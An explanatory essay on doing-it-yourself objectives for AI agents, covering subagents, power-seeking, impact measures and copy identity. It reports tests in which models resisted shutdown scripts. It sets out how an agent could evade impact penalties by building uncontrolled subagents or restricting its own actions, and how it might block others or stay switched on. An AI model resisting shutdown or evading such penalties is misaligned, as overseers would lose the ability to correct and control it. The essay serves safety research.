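# Forbidding AI Agents to Delegate: Doing-It-Yourself Objectives and Multi-Agent Systems

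## What is a doing-it-yourself objective, and what is an orchestrator?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it finishes the task or gives up. Many agent products now let one agent start others and divide the work among them. An AI system satisfies a doing-it-yourself objective only if it brings about the result through its own actions. Results produced by other AI systems or hired people don't count, so the system has no reason to delegate. "Doing-it-yourself objective" is a descriptive phrase, not an established term. The argument for such an objective is safety, since a system that must do all its own work has less room to extend its reach, but the objection is that some work then goes undone or arrives late.

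Suppose a company gives an AI system 100 contracts to translate from Portuguese into English. The system can translate them itself, start ten more agents and give each ten contracts, or, if it has a web browser and a budget, hire a human translator. All three methods may produce the same 100 files. An outcome objective, which requires only that the result occur, counts all three as successes. A doing-it-yourself objective counts only the translations that the system made itself.

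### Agents, subagents and orchestrators

An agent gets most things done through tool calls. A tool call is a request to a program, such as a search engine or a compiler, that returns a result. For example, an agent might use a tool call to look up a Portuguese term in an online legal glossary.

Developers measure text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and a model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. If each contract is 8,000 tokens long and its English translation is about the same length, the job requires reading 800,000 tokens and writing another 800,000. A single agent has to pass all of that through one context window, clearing out old material as it goes. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, warns that a session can become less reliable as notes, logs and other clutter pile up in it.

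A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, usually with its own context window. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends using one for any side task that would flood the main conversation with material nobody will need again, because the subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary. If ten subagents split the contracts, each would read 80,000 tokens and write about as many, and none would see the other 90 contracts.

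An orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. OpenAI calls it the "root agent" in the multi-agent feature of its GPT-6.2 models. The root agent can create a subagent, message it, give it more work, interrupt it or wait for it, and it writes the final answer. Subagents can also start their own subagents. An orchestrator has authority over its subagents. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, a Claude orchestrator relates to its subagents roughly as a customer relates to Claude. It gives them instructions and treats what they send back as information, not as orders it must obey.

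An orchestrator may spend the whole week assigning files, chasing late ones and reconciling two subagents' translations of the same clause, without translating a contract itself. By the standard of a doing-it-yourself objective, it will have achieved nothing. A single-agent system, in which one agent makes all the decisions in one loop, can meet that standard, but a multi-agent system, in which two or more agents share the task, cannot, at least when judged by the orchestrator's own score.

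A subagent differs from a glossary because it has discretion. It decides how to render an indemnity clause, as a human translator does, whereas a glossary only returns an entry. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, define delegation as one entity charging another with the fulfilment of its goals. They stress that the delegate needs some freedom of action to be useful, a point that economists' models of bosses and workers tend to leave out. Without that freedom, the delegate cannot apply its better knowledge or its spare time, but the same freedom causes trouble when its goals differ from those of whoever hired it. Delegation, then, means handing part of a task to another decision-maker that has some discretion over how to do it. Korinek and Balwit also hold that there is no exact threshold at which a machine becomes an agent, so some cases will be hard to classify.

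### The two objectives, written out

Number the contracts from 1 to 100 and call the AI system i. Let T(k) equal 1 if an adequate English version of contract k exists by Friday, and 0 otherwise. Let S(i, k) equal 1 if that version exists and system i did the translating, and 0 otherwise. The two objectives are then:

Outcome objective = T(1) × T(2) × … × T(100)

Doing-it-yourself objective for i = S(i, 1) × S(i, 2) × … × S(i, 100)

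Each product equals 1 only if every factor does.

| What happens by Friday | Outcome objective | Doing-it-yourself objective |
|---|---|---|
| The system translates all 100 contracts | 1 | 1 |
| Ten subagents translate ten contracts each | 1 | 0 |
| A hired translator does all 100 | 1 | 0 |
| The system does 99 and a freelancer does one | 1 | 0 |
| The company's own staff do them, unasked | 1 | 0 |
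| The system does 60 and runs out of time | 0 | 0 |

It is harsh to reduce the whole score to zero because the freelancer translated one contract. A designer could instead score the system by the share of contracts it translated itself, 0.99 in that case. But then a little delegation would lower the score only a little, and the system may well decide that delegating the hardest contract is worth the loss.

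Since S(i, k) can never exceed T(k), anything that satisfies the doing-it-yourself objective also satisfies the outcome objective, but not the reverse. The loss in the chance of success from forbidding delegation is the highest chance that any plan offers, including plans that delegate, minus the highest chance that any solo plan offers. This difference cannot be negative, because a system that is allowed to delegate can also choose not to.

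That holds for the best possible plans, but real systems do not always find them. An agent allowed to delegate can split up a job that it should have kept whole. OpenAI advises developers to prefer one agent when each step depends directly on the one before, or when several agents would compete for the same resource. So an experiment could well find that a team does worse than a single agent without contradicting the algebra.

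The doing-it-yourself objective gives no credit for delegated translations, but it does not penalise delegation either. A system that hired someone to rent it more servers and then translated all 100 contracts itself would still score 1. A ban on delegation is stricter because it requires the agent to do all of the work itself, whether that rule is in the objective or in the software. To make an objective work as a ban, its designer has to add a penalty for any use of helpers, or else remove the helpers.

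### Aims that refer to their holder

Unlike the formula for the outcome objective, the formula for the doing-it-yourself objective contains an i. Moral philosophers have argued about this difference for half a century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Thomas Nagel drew the distinction in 1970, using the terms "subjective" and "objective". Derek Parfit introduced "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" in 1984, and Nagel then adopted Parfit's terms.

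Nagel's test classifies a reason for action by the form of the general principle behind it. The principle is written with a variable p for the person who has the reason, and the reason is agent-relative if p appears in the principle's condition and agent-neutral otherwise. "If an act will make someone happy, p has reason to promote it" is agent-neutral, because the happiness can be anyone's. "If an act will make p's friend happy, p has reason to promote it" is agent-relative. Utilitarianism, which tells everyone to promote welfare no matter whose it is, is the standard agent-neutral theory, and egoism, which tells each person to promote their own, is the standard agent-relative one. Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, restates the test as whether the consideration contains an indexical link, in effect a "my", between the agent and what the consideration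 is about.

Parfit distinguished agent-neutral theories, which give everyone common aims, from agent-relative theories, which give different people different aims. Suppose the company assigns two AI systems to the same pile of contracts. Under the outcome objective, a contract finished by either system advances the objectives of both. Under doing-it-yourself objectives, the systems compete even though the company gave them identically worded objectives, because the first system's objective requires the first system to translate contract 37 and the second's requires the second to do it.

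Parfit also pointed out that every reason for action refers to its owner in one trivial sense, because nobody can have a reason to perform an act that only someone else could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore counts only non-trivial references. The phrase "through its own actions" can be trivial in a similar way, since starting ten subagents or paying a freelancer is also an action of the system's own. A doing-it-yourself objective has to require that the system do the translating itself. A designer who leaves out that requirement has unintentionally written an outcome objective.

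If my reason not to steal is that I should minimise my own stealing, then preventing five thefts by other people gives me no reason to steal, but preventing several later thefts of my own does. Philosophers who defend such rules therefore usually tie them to the moment of acting as well as to the person. Similarly, an AI system that aimed to minimise its own delegation over a month could justify hiring a helper today to avoid hiring five next week. The rule "Do not delegate now", which applies afresh at every step, does not allow this.

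### Where the rule could sit

A designer can put the rule against delegation in the system's objective, in its instructions, or in the software around it. These options fail in different ways, so people are wrong to treat them as the same.

Korinek and Balwit count something as an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. In that sense, a system wants to do its own work if it keeps doing so when helpers are freely available, and it need not have an inner life. A developer would have to train that in. Similar rules already exist on other subjects. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith list a few hard constraints, such as never helping with a biological weapons attack, and explain that these restrict what Claude itself does rather than set goals for it to promote in the world. They accept the awkward consequence that Claude should not undermine appropriate human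 oversight even to stop somebody else's far more dangerous attack, and they expect predictability in return. These constraints are agent-relative rules, and Anthropic, a leading developer, trains on the document that contains them. They don't ban delegation, since the same constitution provides for Claude running subagents, and Anthropic concedes that training may fail to produce the behaviour the document describes.

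An instruction is far easier to supply. One of the sample messages that OpenAI offers developers begins "Do not spawn subagents unless the user explicitly asks". Another is an instruction for the same model to use subagents whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality. By changing one sentence, a developer can switch an agent between mostly working alone and delegating on its own initiative at any time. The restriction also depends on the model obeying it.

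Software limits on delegation rely less on the model's good behaviour. Developers must turn on OpenAI's multi-agent feature in the request before the root agent can start subagents. Codex's multi-agent tools are on by default, but OpenAI provides a setting to disable them. Anthropic tells developers that Claude starts subagents through a tool named Agent, so an agent without that tool can't start them that way. It may still have other ways to delegate. For example, if it has a browser and a company credit card, it can hire the translator.

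Most of the current evidence comes from experiments that compare two software systems on the same tasks, one that can start subagents and one that cannot. We can learn a good deal from these experiments about how much work an agent can do alone, and that should carry over to an agent that works alone because it wants to. They reveal much less about how such an agent would behave, because they provide only indirect evidence about what a system wants. An agent with an outcome objective still has every reason to look for another helper if its subagent tool is removed, while an agent with a doing-it-yourself objective would not want a translator's help even if it were offered.

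The company with the 100 contracts has an outcome objective: it wants them in English by Friday and doesn't much care which agent i does the work. If a competitor's system shares out the work and delivers on Wednesday, someone will have to explain to the customer what was gained by taking two more days. What do people lose by forbidding AI agents to delegate, and will anyone accept the loss?

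## Why might forbidding delegation make an AI system safer?

A doing-it-yourself objective may make a system safer, in return for a later delivery, by limiting its reach, meaning how many people, machines and other resources the system has reason to bring under its influence. Resources such as money and computing power help with most goals. Much of their usefulness comes from getting others to act, and money very often buys somebody else's work. A system that earns credit only for its own work gains nothing from using resources this way, so it has less reason to gather them.

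Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why resources matter by treating power as the number of options open to an agent. Other things equal, an agent with more options is more likely to have one that leads to an outcome it prefers. Carlsmith notes that systems with harmless objectives also have an incentive to seek power, but that an objective can specify which kinds of power-seeking are acceptable. A doing-it-yourself objective crudely attempts this by removing one very common reason for wanting money.

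Suppose an insurer has a backlog of 5,000 claim files. An AI system processes 40 files an hour, runs for 10 hours and scores a point for each file that counts. Under an outcome objective, every processed file counts, no matter who processes it, so each helper as fast as the system adds up to 400 points. Twelve helpers would clear the backlog, so the system has an incentive to get the money to pay all twelve. Under a doing-it-yourself objective, only the files it processes itself count, so its score is 40 × 10 = 400, however many helpers it could pay. Spending an hour on recruitment would lower that score to 360.

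### What the limit leaves out

The score of 400 is the system's speed multiplied by its running time, and the system can try to raise either. With enough extra computing power to handle 80 files an hour, it would score 800. A data centre that runs one very fast system can be as big as one that runs a thousand slow ones, so the rule doesn't limit how much hardware a system might try to acquire. Other people can't earn the system points by handling files, but they are still useful to it because they can supply electricity, servers, money and legal permission to keep running.

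The running time is more worrying. If the insurer switches the system off after four hours, with 160 files done, and an equally fast replacement takes over at once, the system loses nothing under an outcome objective but loses the other 240 points under a doing-it-yourself objective. More generally, if the remaining work is worth V and the chance that somebody else would finish it is p, a system that is shut down loses (1 − p) × V under the outcome objective and all of V under the doing-it-yourself objective. If p is 0.9, the system that must do its own work has ten times as much to gain by staying on.

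*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that complicates the case for forbidding delegation. Given some assumptions about rational preference, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on to what it expects from being shut down will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. There is some experimental evidence of such behaviour. Thorstad describes a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told that a more capable system would replace them. An agent with an outcome objective would do the same, since the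 problems would still get solved, although the models may have complied for some other reason. A better replacement would give an agent with a doing-it-yourself objective no reason to stop.

In response to the theorem, Thorstad argues that a request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm. An agent that cares about people's preferences may therefore comply even if it would rather have continued. This is plausible, but it depends on the agent having such values, and an objective based only on the number of files handled does not include them.

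The system may also get in the way of others. Suppose only 400 files are left and a clerk comes in early and does 100 of them. The system can now score at most 300, so it had a reason to lock the folder beforehand. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that power need not be competitive. If friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any one of them could settle the toppings, each has complete power at no one's expense. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. A doing-it-yourself objective makes the system and the clerk rivals, as it did the two systems sharing a pile of contracts.

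A designer could try to remove the rivalry by scoring the system on the share it completes of the files that others leave. But with a backlog of 5,000 files, a system that can do 400 itself would raise its score from 8% to 100% if it could get other people to do the other 4,600. Crediting the system for work that others do unprompted therefore also gives it a reason to delegate.

| Kind of reach | Effect of crediting only the system's own work |
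|---|---|
| Hiring people or starting subagents to handle files | No longer worth anything |
| Persuading another department to handle files | No longer worth anything |
| Faster chips and more memory for itself | Still valuable |
| Hiring people to supply power, money or access | Still valuable |
| Staying switched on | More valuable |
| Keeping others away from the files | Newly valuable |

A penalty for any use of helpers would discourage the hired suppliers too, but it would do nothing about the last two rows.

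### How much depends on the goal

Resources help with most goals, but this does not show that a system will pursue them. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars might help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is not trying to earn it, because the time it would take is worth more. An agent whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and hoard resources, since that would delay the milk.

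The filing system faces the same kind of calculation. If it spends an hour finding a faster server, it files 40 fewer documents in that hour and has nine hours left, so the search is worthwhile only if the server raises its speed above 44.4 files an hour. Recruiting a helper also takes an hour, but the helper then handles 360 files. Under an outcome objective those files count, so recruiting is well worth the hour. Under a doing-it-yourself objective they don't, so the system would only lose 40 files. The rule therefore changes what is rational for the system to pursue.

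Gallow also models our ignorance of an agent's desires by treating them as random. In a one-off choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more acts or a sequence of choices, it is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards resources or survival. An agent that likes having many choices might even prefer repeated rounds of Russian roulette to a safe option that ends the game.

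Tarsney finds the fear of power-seeking more justified. In this model, an agent's position is the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery another offers plus some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, because it can then do better whatever its goals are.

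Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly about what counts as the same outcome. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that an agent that survives could still get whatever its death would have led to by doing nothing, so survival only adds options. Gallow lets agents care how an outcome came about, so surviving but doing nothing is a different outcome from dying, and an agent could prefer either. A doing-it-yourself objective also depends on how an outcome comes about. Money for twelve helpers adds the lottery in which all 5,000 files are almost certain to be finished, but the system values it no more than the lotteries it already had. A faster chip would let the system finish more files itself, which it does value.

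No single measure of power can settle such cases for every goal. Tarsney proves this with a choice between a veto and a boost. With four possible outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other three equally likely, while the boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the veto, which is certain to satisfy it, than with the boost, which has a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. An all-or-nothing doing-it-yourself objective pushes a system towards being like the second agent, because it rejects many outcomes that an outcome objective would accept.

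Tarsney argues that power-seeking is easiest to predict for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome it chooses. A filing system with that ability could prevent anyone from switching it off or reaching the files first. The rule therefore gives the least protection against the most capable systems. Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power. If the objective stops at 400 files and the system already has a 99% chance of finishing them, more power can raise that chance by at most one percentage point. This is a strong argument for small, finite tasks, but an outcome objective can also be small and finite.

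Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents have several goals at once. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank even if escape were certain, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Predicting a catastrophe therefore requires showing that AI agents would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Some of the evidence against this is weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds, but an answer in a chat is a poor guide to what an agent does with real tools. The logical point is still sound. A doing-it-yourself objective is probably unnecessary to keep a system with scruples from hiring an army, and it would leave a system without scruples with plenty of reasons to seize a data centre.

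### What a rule about "itself" can miss

Other researchers have tried to limit a system's reach directly with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world, or its own power over the world, too much. Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty based on test goals, which the agent is not really asked to pursue. Write Q(i, s, a) for the total reward the agent could expect on test goal i if it took action a in situation s and from then on pursued that goal as well as it could. Let 0 stand for doing nothing. With N test goals, the penalty is a sum of differences in attainable value:

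Penalty(s, a) = |Q(1, s, a) − Q(1, s, 0)| + … + |Q(N, s, a) − Q(N, s, 0)|

Score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the real task, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Scale adjusts for the units used to measure the test goals. Suppose one test goal is to sort letters. If renting a server would let the agent sort 500 letters in a day instead of 300, renting it would add 200 to the penalty, even if the agent never sorts a letter. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends this idea to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ as the system runs, to control how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

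Stuart Armstrong (2020) found a way round the penalty in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. His example is a grid on which a robot earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The only test goal is to reach a red button, and in one version the robot is penalized only for becoming better at reaching it than if it had done nothing from the start. The robot starts eight moves from the red button. If each move of delay cuts the value of getting there by a tenth, the attainable value at the start is 0.9 to the power 8, or about 0.43. A short corridor to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where the value is 0.9, so a robot that walks down the corridor incurs a penalty of about 0.47. If λ is high, the robot has to take a long, winding corridor instead.

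But it can also build a second robot from nearby parts and send that one down the short corridor. The first robot stays eight moves from the red button, so its attainable value is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero. The second robot is now one step from the red button, but the formula only measures what the first robot could achieve if it changed its plans, and ignores what the second could do if it changed its own.

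The method works only if the first robot gives up some control. If it could shout "go south" and the second robot would obey, it could get the red button pressed in one move, and its attainable value would rise sharply. It therefore fixes the second robot's program before giving it legs. *In theory*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes a more general method. The subagent watches its maker, takes itself apart if its maker starts pursuing a test goal, and otherwise works on the real task. The maker's attainable value on every test goal then stays the same. This assumes that the agent can build the subagent in a single step, and Armstrong admits that the argument is most open to criticism when applied to the real, gradual process of building one.

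The subagent's freedom depends on the baseline the formula uses. If the formula compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, the first robot can do nothing from then on, incur no penalty and leave the second completely unrestrained. If it compares the present with a world in which the first robot had never acted, some restrictions remain, so the second robot may stand beside the red button but must not press it. Armstrong describes the change as a slide from lacking the power to do something to merely not doing it.

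A doing-it-yourself objective would only partly repair the penalty. It stops the version in which a second robot presses the blue button, since only the first robot's own step would count. But Armstrong gives another version with no subagent. If the robot can first make itself unable to turn while walking, and so unable to turn off towards the red button, it can go straight down the short corridor and press the blue button itself without a penalty. The objective doesn't prevent this, because the robot does all the work itself. More generally, an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions.

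One commenter on the post complained that the penalty does not distinguish subagents from humans. If designers simply drop the comparison with doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to stop any person nearby from becoming too good at a test goal. The same commenter asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and the commenter suspected that a robust measure would need a lot of such detail about the world. Alex Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction.

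Turner's fix was to penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its real goal, rather than a separate test goal. A subagent that kept this measure low would also hinder the agent's real work, so the agent would have little reason to build it. Armstrong answered that the agent could still time the construction so that building and pausing looked equally good, and could do nothing once the subagent existed. Turner largely accepted the underlying point about self-imposed restrictions, but thought a better design might deal with it. Turner has since rejected the assumption that a reward function gives a trained system its goal. On this view, rewarding a system for doing its own work would not necessarily make it want to do that work.

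A rule about "the agent itself" gives the agent a reason to change what counts as itself. An agent penalized for its own power has a reason to place power in a subagent it doesn't control, while one rewarded for its own work has a reason to count its workers as part of itself. As Armstrong remarks, if one robot controls another completely, the second robot's actions are really the first's. A doing-it-yourself system could say the same of a thousand very tightly controlled subagents. A ban would need a reliable test for what counts as a subagent, and Armstrong considers that a hard problem, since even a boulder pushed in the right direction can do a subagent's job.

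### Subagents that can be switched off

If a ban fails, or a company lifts it, much depends on what kind of subagents the agent builds. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, considers an agent that avoids creating an unstoppable subagent to build petrol cars, because its objective penalizes finished petrol cars. The agent has no similar reason to make sure that a subagent building only petrol engines can be stopped, because an engine is not a finished car. Holtman still expects agents to keep some control over their subagents in most situations, even if this takes extra resources, because a subagent they can stop and redirect is more useful to them. Armstrong's robot is an exception, because it escapes its penalty by giving control away.

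Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible lives of the same length. Such an agent may prefer one ten-hour run to another, but has no preference between a ten-hour run and a twenty-hour one. Given some further conditions, it won't give up anything to change when it is shut down. This would remove the extra reason to stay on that a doing-it-yourself objective creates. The drawback is that our filing system, trained this way, would not spend one minute, worth two-thirds of a file, asking for an extra hour worth 40 files. Thorstad describes small test worlds in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game from two moves to five. Ordinary agents learn to press the button when that brings more coins, while agents trained on Thornley's plan choose between the short game and the long one at random, however many coins the long one offers.

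Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that an agent like this always prefers to create subagents that also accept shutdown, but offers some reassurance. A model is a long list of numbers, so exact copies are easy to make, and they inherit the original's indifference to when they are shut down. To make an equally capable subagent without that indifference, the agent would probably have to train one, and it would then face its own problem of getting the new system to do what it wants. The agent also wouldn't go to extra trouble to hide what it was building from people who might shut it down, so they would have a good chance of noticing.

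The point about copies is convincing, but it doesn't cover other developers' models. An agent with internet access could delegate to one that nobody has trained in this way. Thornley also gives a case in which the agent would build a robot before a coin toss, to resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin landed a certain way. The agent would build the robot if it were free but not if it cost a dollar, so the case is reassuring only while helpers cost something.

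A doing-it-yourself objective would make the problem rarer, because a system that gets no credit for its subagents' work has little reason to create them. But Thornley's reassurance is strongest for exact copies, which are also the hardest subagents to count as separate agents. If a system runs ten copies of itself on 400 files each, it is unclear whether ten agents shared the work or one agent handled all 4,000 files itself.

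## Do tool calls, subagents and copies count as delegation?

Five years before publishing the example of the two robots, Armstrong doubted that anyone could define a subagent. In the 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asks whether a subagent could be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. Even a pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a very slow computer.

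Armstrong's best suggestion is to look for things that both react and plan. For example, a meteor heading for Earth ought to have enormous effects, but if planners are present, they will divert it and it will have hardly any. Armstrong then explains that this fails as a definition because an AI with a reason to hide its subagents would program them not to react in whatever way the definition describes. Any test that hinders the system has the same weakness, so a ban works best when the system cannot rewrite its helpers to pass the test.

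Armstrong, in a later comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, called the general problem unsolved and probably unsolvable. A reply pointed out that a penalty for changing the world doesn't require a way to identify subagents. It only requires a way to identify the situation before one existed, so that the system can be penalised for leaving it. That may help an impact measure, but it doesn't help a ban on delegation. A system that translates 100 contracts by itself also changes the world, so the ban has to depend on who made the change.

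A company that wants such a rule can usually ignore odd cases like meteors and piles of rocks. It has to classify ordinary software and people, and it could use at least five tests.

### What the helper is like

One test is whether the helper would behave differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent this way. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size can block a pipe very efficiently, but it fails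 the test because it would stay where it was if the pipe were wider.

A thermostat fails this test. If an electrician rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reward, because the training process adapts but the finished system generally does not.

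A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, are also usually fixed while it runs, but a subagent can still pass the test. Kenton and colleagues note how easy it is to tell a human that the consequences of an action have changed. People can tell a language model in the same way, but not a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. For example, a translating subagent that learns that the customer's software deletes every sentence containing a semicolon will probably stop using semicolons.

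The point about design processes also applies to scripts. If an AI system writes a short program to rename 100 files, the program won't adapt to anything, but the AI would have written it differently for a different customer. All the adapting happened in the AI, which is a good reason to credit the AI with the renaming.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which builds on this work, objects that the answer depends on how somebody draws the diagram. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* needs the modeller to include "mechanism" variables, such as the mouse's decision rule or the chance that the cheese is on the right, but it doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. The same situation contains an agent only when the diagram includes these variables. The algorithm is also theoretical, so a company can't simply run it on new software, and the test works better as a question for a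 person to ask than as a way to detect agents automatically.

Discretion, which Korinek and Balwit consider essential to delegation, is easier to check. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe an agent that has to plan a poetry reading. The agent, not a human, must decide where to hold the event, whom to invite and what to do about clashing schedules. They think the whole point of delegating is to avoid having to make such decisions.

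Discretion should mean control over something that the person who set the task would care about, not just a choice between several correct answers. Unlike a calculator asked for 17 × 23, a compiler has many correct answers, because different machine instructions can carry out the same program, but hardly anyone would call its choice delegation, since the program does the same thing either way. A translator who chooses between "indemnify" and "compensate", however, may change what the customer has agreed to. Discretion comes in degrees, and a subagent with a fixed glossary and a style guide has less of it than one told to do whatever it thinks best.

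### How the helper is related to its parent

A designer might instead ask whether the helper is a different AI from the agent. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of a debate in which two models argue and a third judges. All three may have the same weights, and the two debaters may have very similar prompts, but training gives them different incentives. Whether the debate involves one, two or three AIs depends on which of these facts matters.

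Arbel and colleagues think goals matter most, at least for the law, in deciding whether two systems are one agent or two. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If both are happy whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to treat them as one. By this reasoning, two systems with the same weights but competing goals are two agents, while systems from different companies could be one if they really shared a goal.

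Testing whether a helper shares the AI's weights or goals is no use on its own for identifying delegation, because a calculator doesn't share them either. The test can help only after another test has shown that the helper makes decisions.

Authority is another possible test. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent delegated if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning a permission they can withdraw that sets out what the agent may do on their behalf. An AI system that gives a subagent the password to the customer's server, so that it can upload finished translations, has passed on authority. A ten-line script with the same password has that authority too, though it exercises no judgement. A subagent that can only read files has very little authority, but it may decide which clauses to report to its parent.

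Ferreira also separates withdrawing an agent's mandate, which ends its right to act for someone, from shutting it down, which ends its operation. Different people may hold these two powers, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. This distinction suggests asking whether a helper keeps working after its parent stops. Armstrong worried about this because switching off the original AI achieves little once it has made subagents to carry on the task. A script that renews a rented server every night also keeps working, although it makes no decisions.

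### Is a copy's work your own?

The word "itself" is easy to apply to a person, who has one body. *The Pando Problem* points out that many ideas in AI safety rest on assumptions about individuality that come from human experience. A doing-it-yourself objective is one of those ideas. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe two robots with the same source code and the same past experiences. They say that whether the first robot should choose as if its decision controlled both depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself".

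*The Multi-Slot Framework* (Orseau, 2014) models the problem mathematically. The model has a row of slots, which can be thought of as computers or robot bodies, each holding at most one agent. At every step the agents act, and the environment may then copy an agent into other slots or delete it. Each remaining agent then sees what has happened and collects any reward. The agents don't interact and are not told which slot they are in.

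An ordinary agent tries to maximise its future reward, but if an agent has copies, its objective must specify which rewards count as its own. Orseau lists several options, including the rewards of its first copy, of all its copies, or of every agent with the same memories, and studies two kinds of agent in detail. A copy-centred agent values all its direct copies equally, while a slot-centred agent values only what happens in one slot.

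Suppose that staying put pays R′ at each step, while moving to another slot pays R. The copy-centred agent moves whenever R is greater than R′, and the slot-centred agent never moves, no matter how large R is. Now suppose the move takes two stages. The environment puts a copy in the new slot, where it earns R, while the original earns nothing and the environment then deletes it. Let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains if it arrives one step later. A copy-centred agent gives the copy and the original a weight of one half each, so if it copies at every step, the value V of its future satisfies:

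V = ½ × (R + γV) + ½ × 0, and therefore V = R / (2 − γ)

Staying is worth R′ / (1 − γ), so the agent copies only if R > R′ × (2 − γ) / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the reward for copying must be more than eleven times the reward for staying. The slot-centred agent still refuses to copy, however large R is. The copying process is the same for both agents, and they differ only in whose rewards they count.

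Oddly, for the ten copies with 400 insurance files each, Orseau's copy-centred agent would count the average, 400, which is no more than one system's work, instead of the total. The full paper, in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel, Orseau and Snaider (2014), explains that the weights must keep the total finite if copies multiply quickly, and acknowledges that equal weights are arbitrary. Averaging still looks quite attractive for a designer, because it lets a system count its copies' work as its own without giving it a reason to make more of them. However, it would still reward the system for moving to a faster computer.

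Orseau also considers agents that have to learn how copying works. A surviving agent never remembers being deleted, so a learner with no information about slots copies whenever R is greater than R′. In a more restricted version, a slot-centred learner keeps copying by choice after enough forced copying, while one that has never copied does not start. Orseau calls this identity by habituation. If real systems behave similarly, whether one treats a copy as itself could depend on how often its developer has copied it.

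Arbel and colleagues discuss the same problem in law. In their example, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and also consults models from other companies. Months later, investigators find that one of the AIs has used a defence contractor's network. Before they can hold any AI responsible, they have to know how many AIs there were. Arbel and colleagues propose looking for groups of AI systems that act together on a coherent set of goals, whatever models or computers they run on.

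A doing-it-yourself objective makes this rule circular. Arbel and colleagues call goals of this kind indexical and think that AI systems may have many of them. If "itself" in the system's objective means the one running instance, each copy has a different goal, so the copies are separate agents and sharing the files is delegation. If "itself" means every copy, they all have the same goal, so they are one agent and sharing the files isn't delegation. Both answers are consistent, so the designer has to choose between them on some basis other than counting goals.

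There is slight evidence about which meaning existing models prefer. In shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues conclude that at least some models care about their copies. That may be right, but the message also makes the shutdown sound more dramatic, which could explain the result. According to *The Artificial Self*, different models tend towards different identities, so a designer shouldn't assume that one answer holds for all models.

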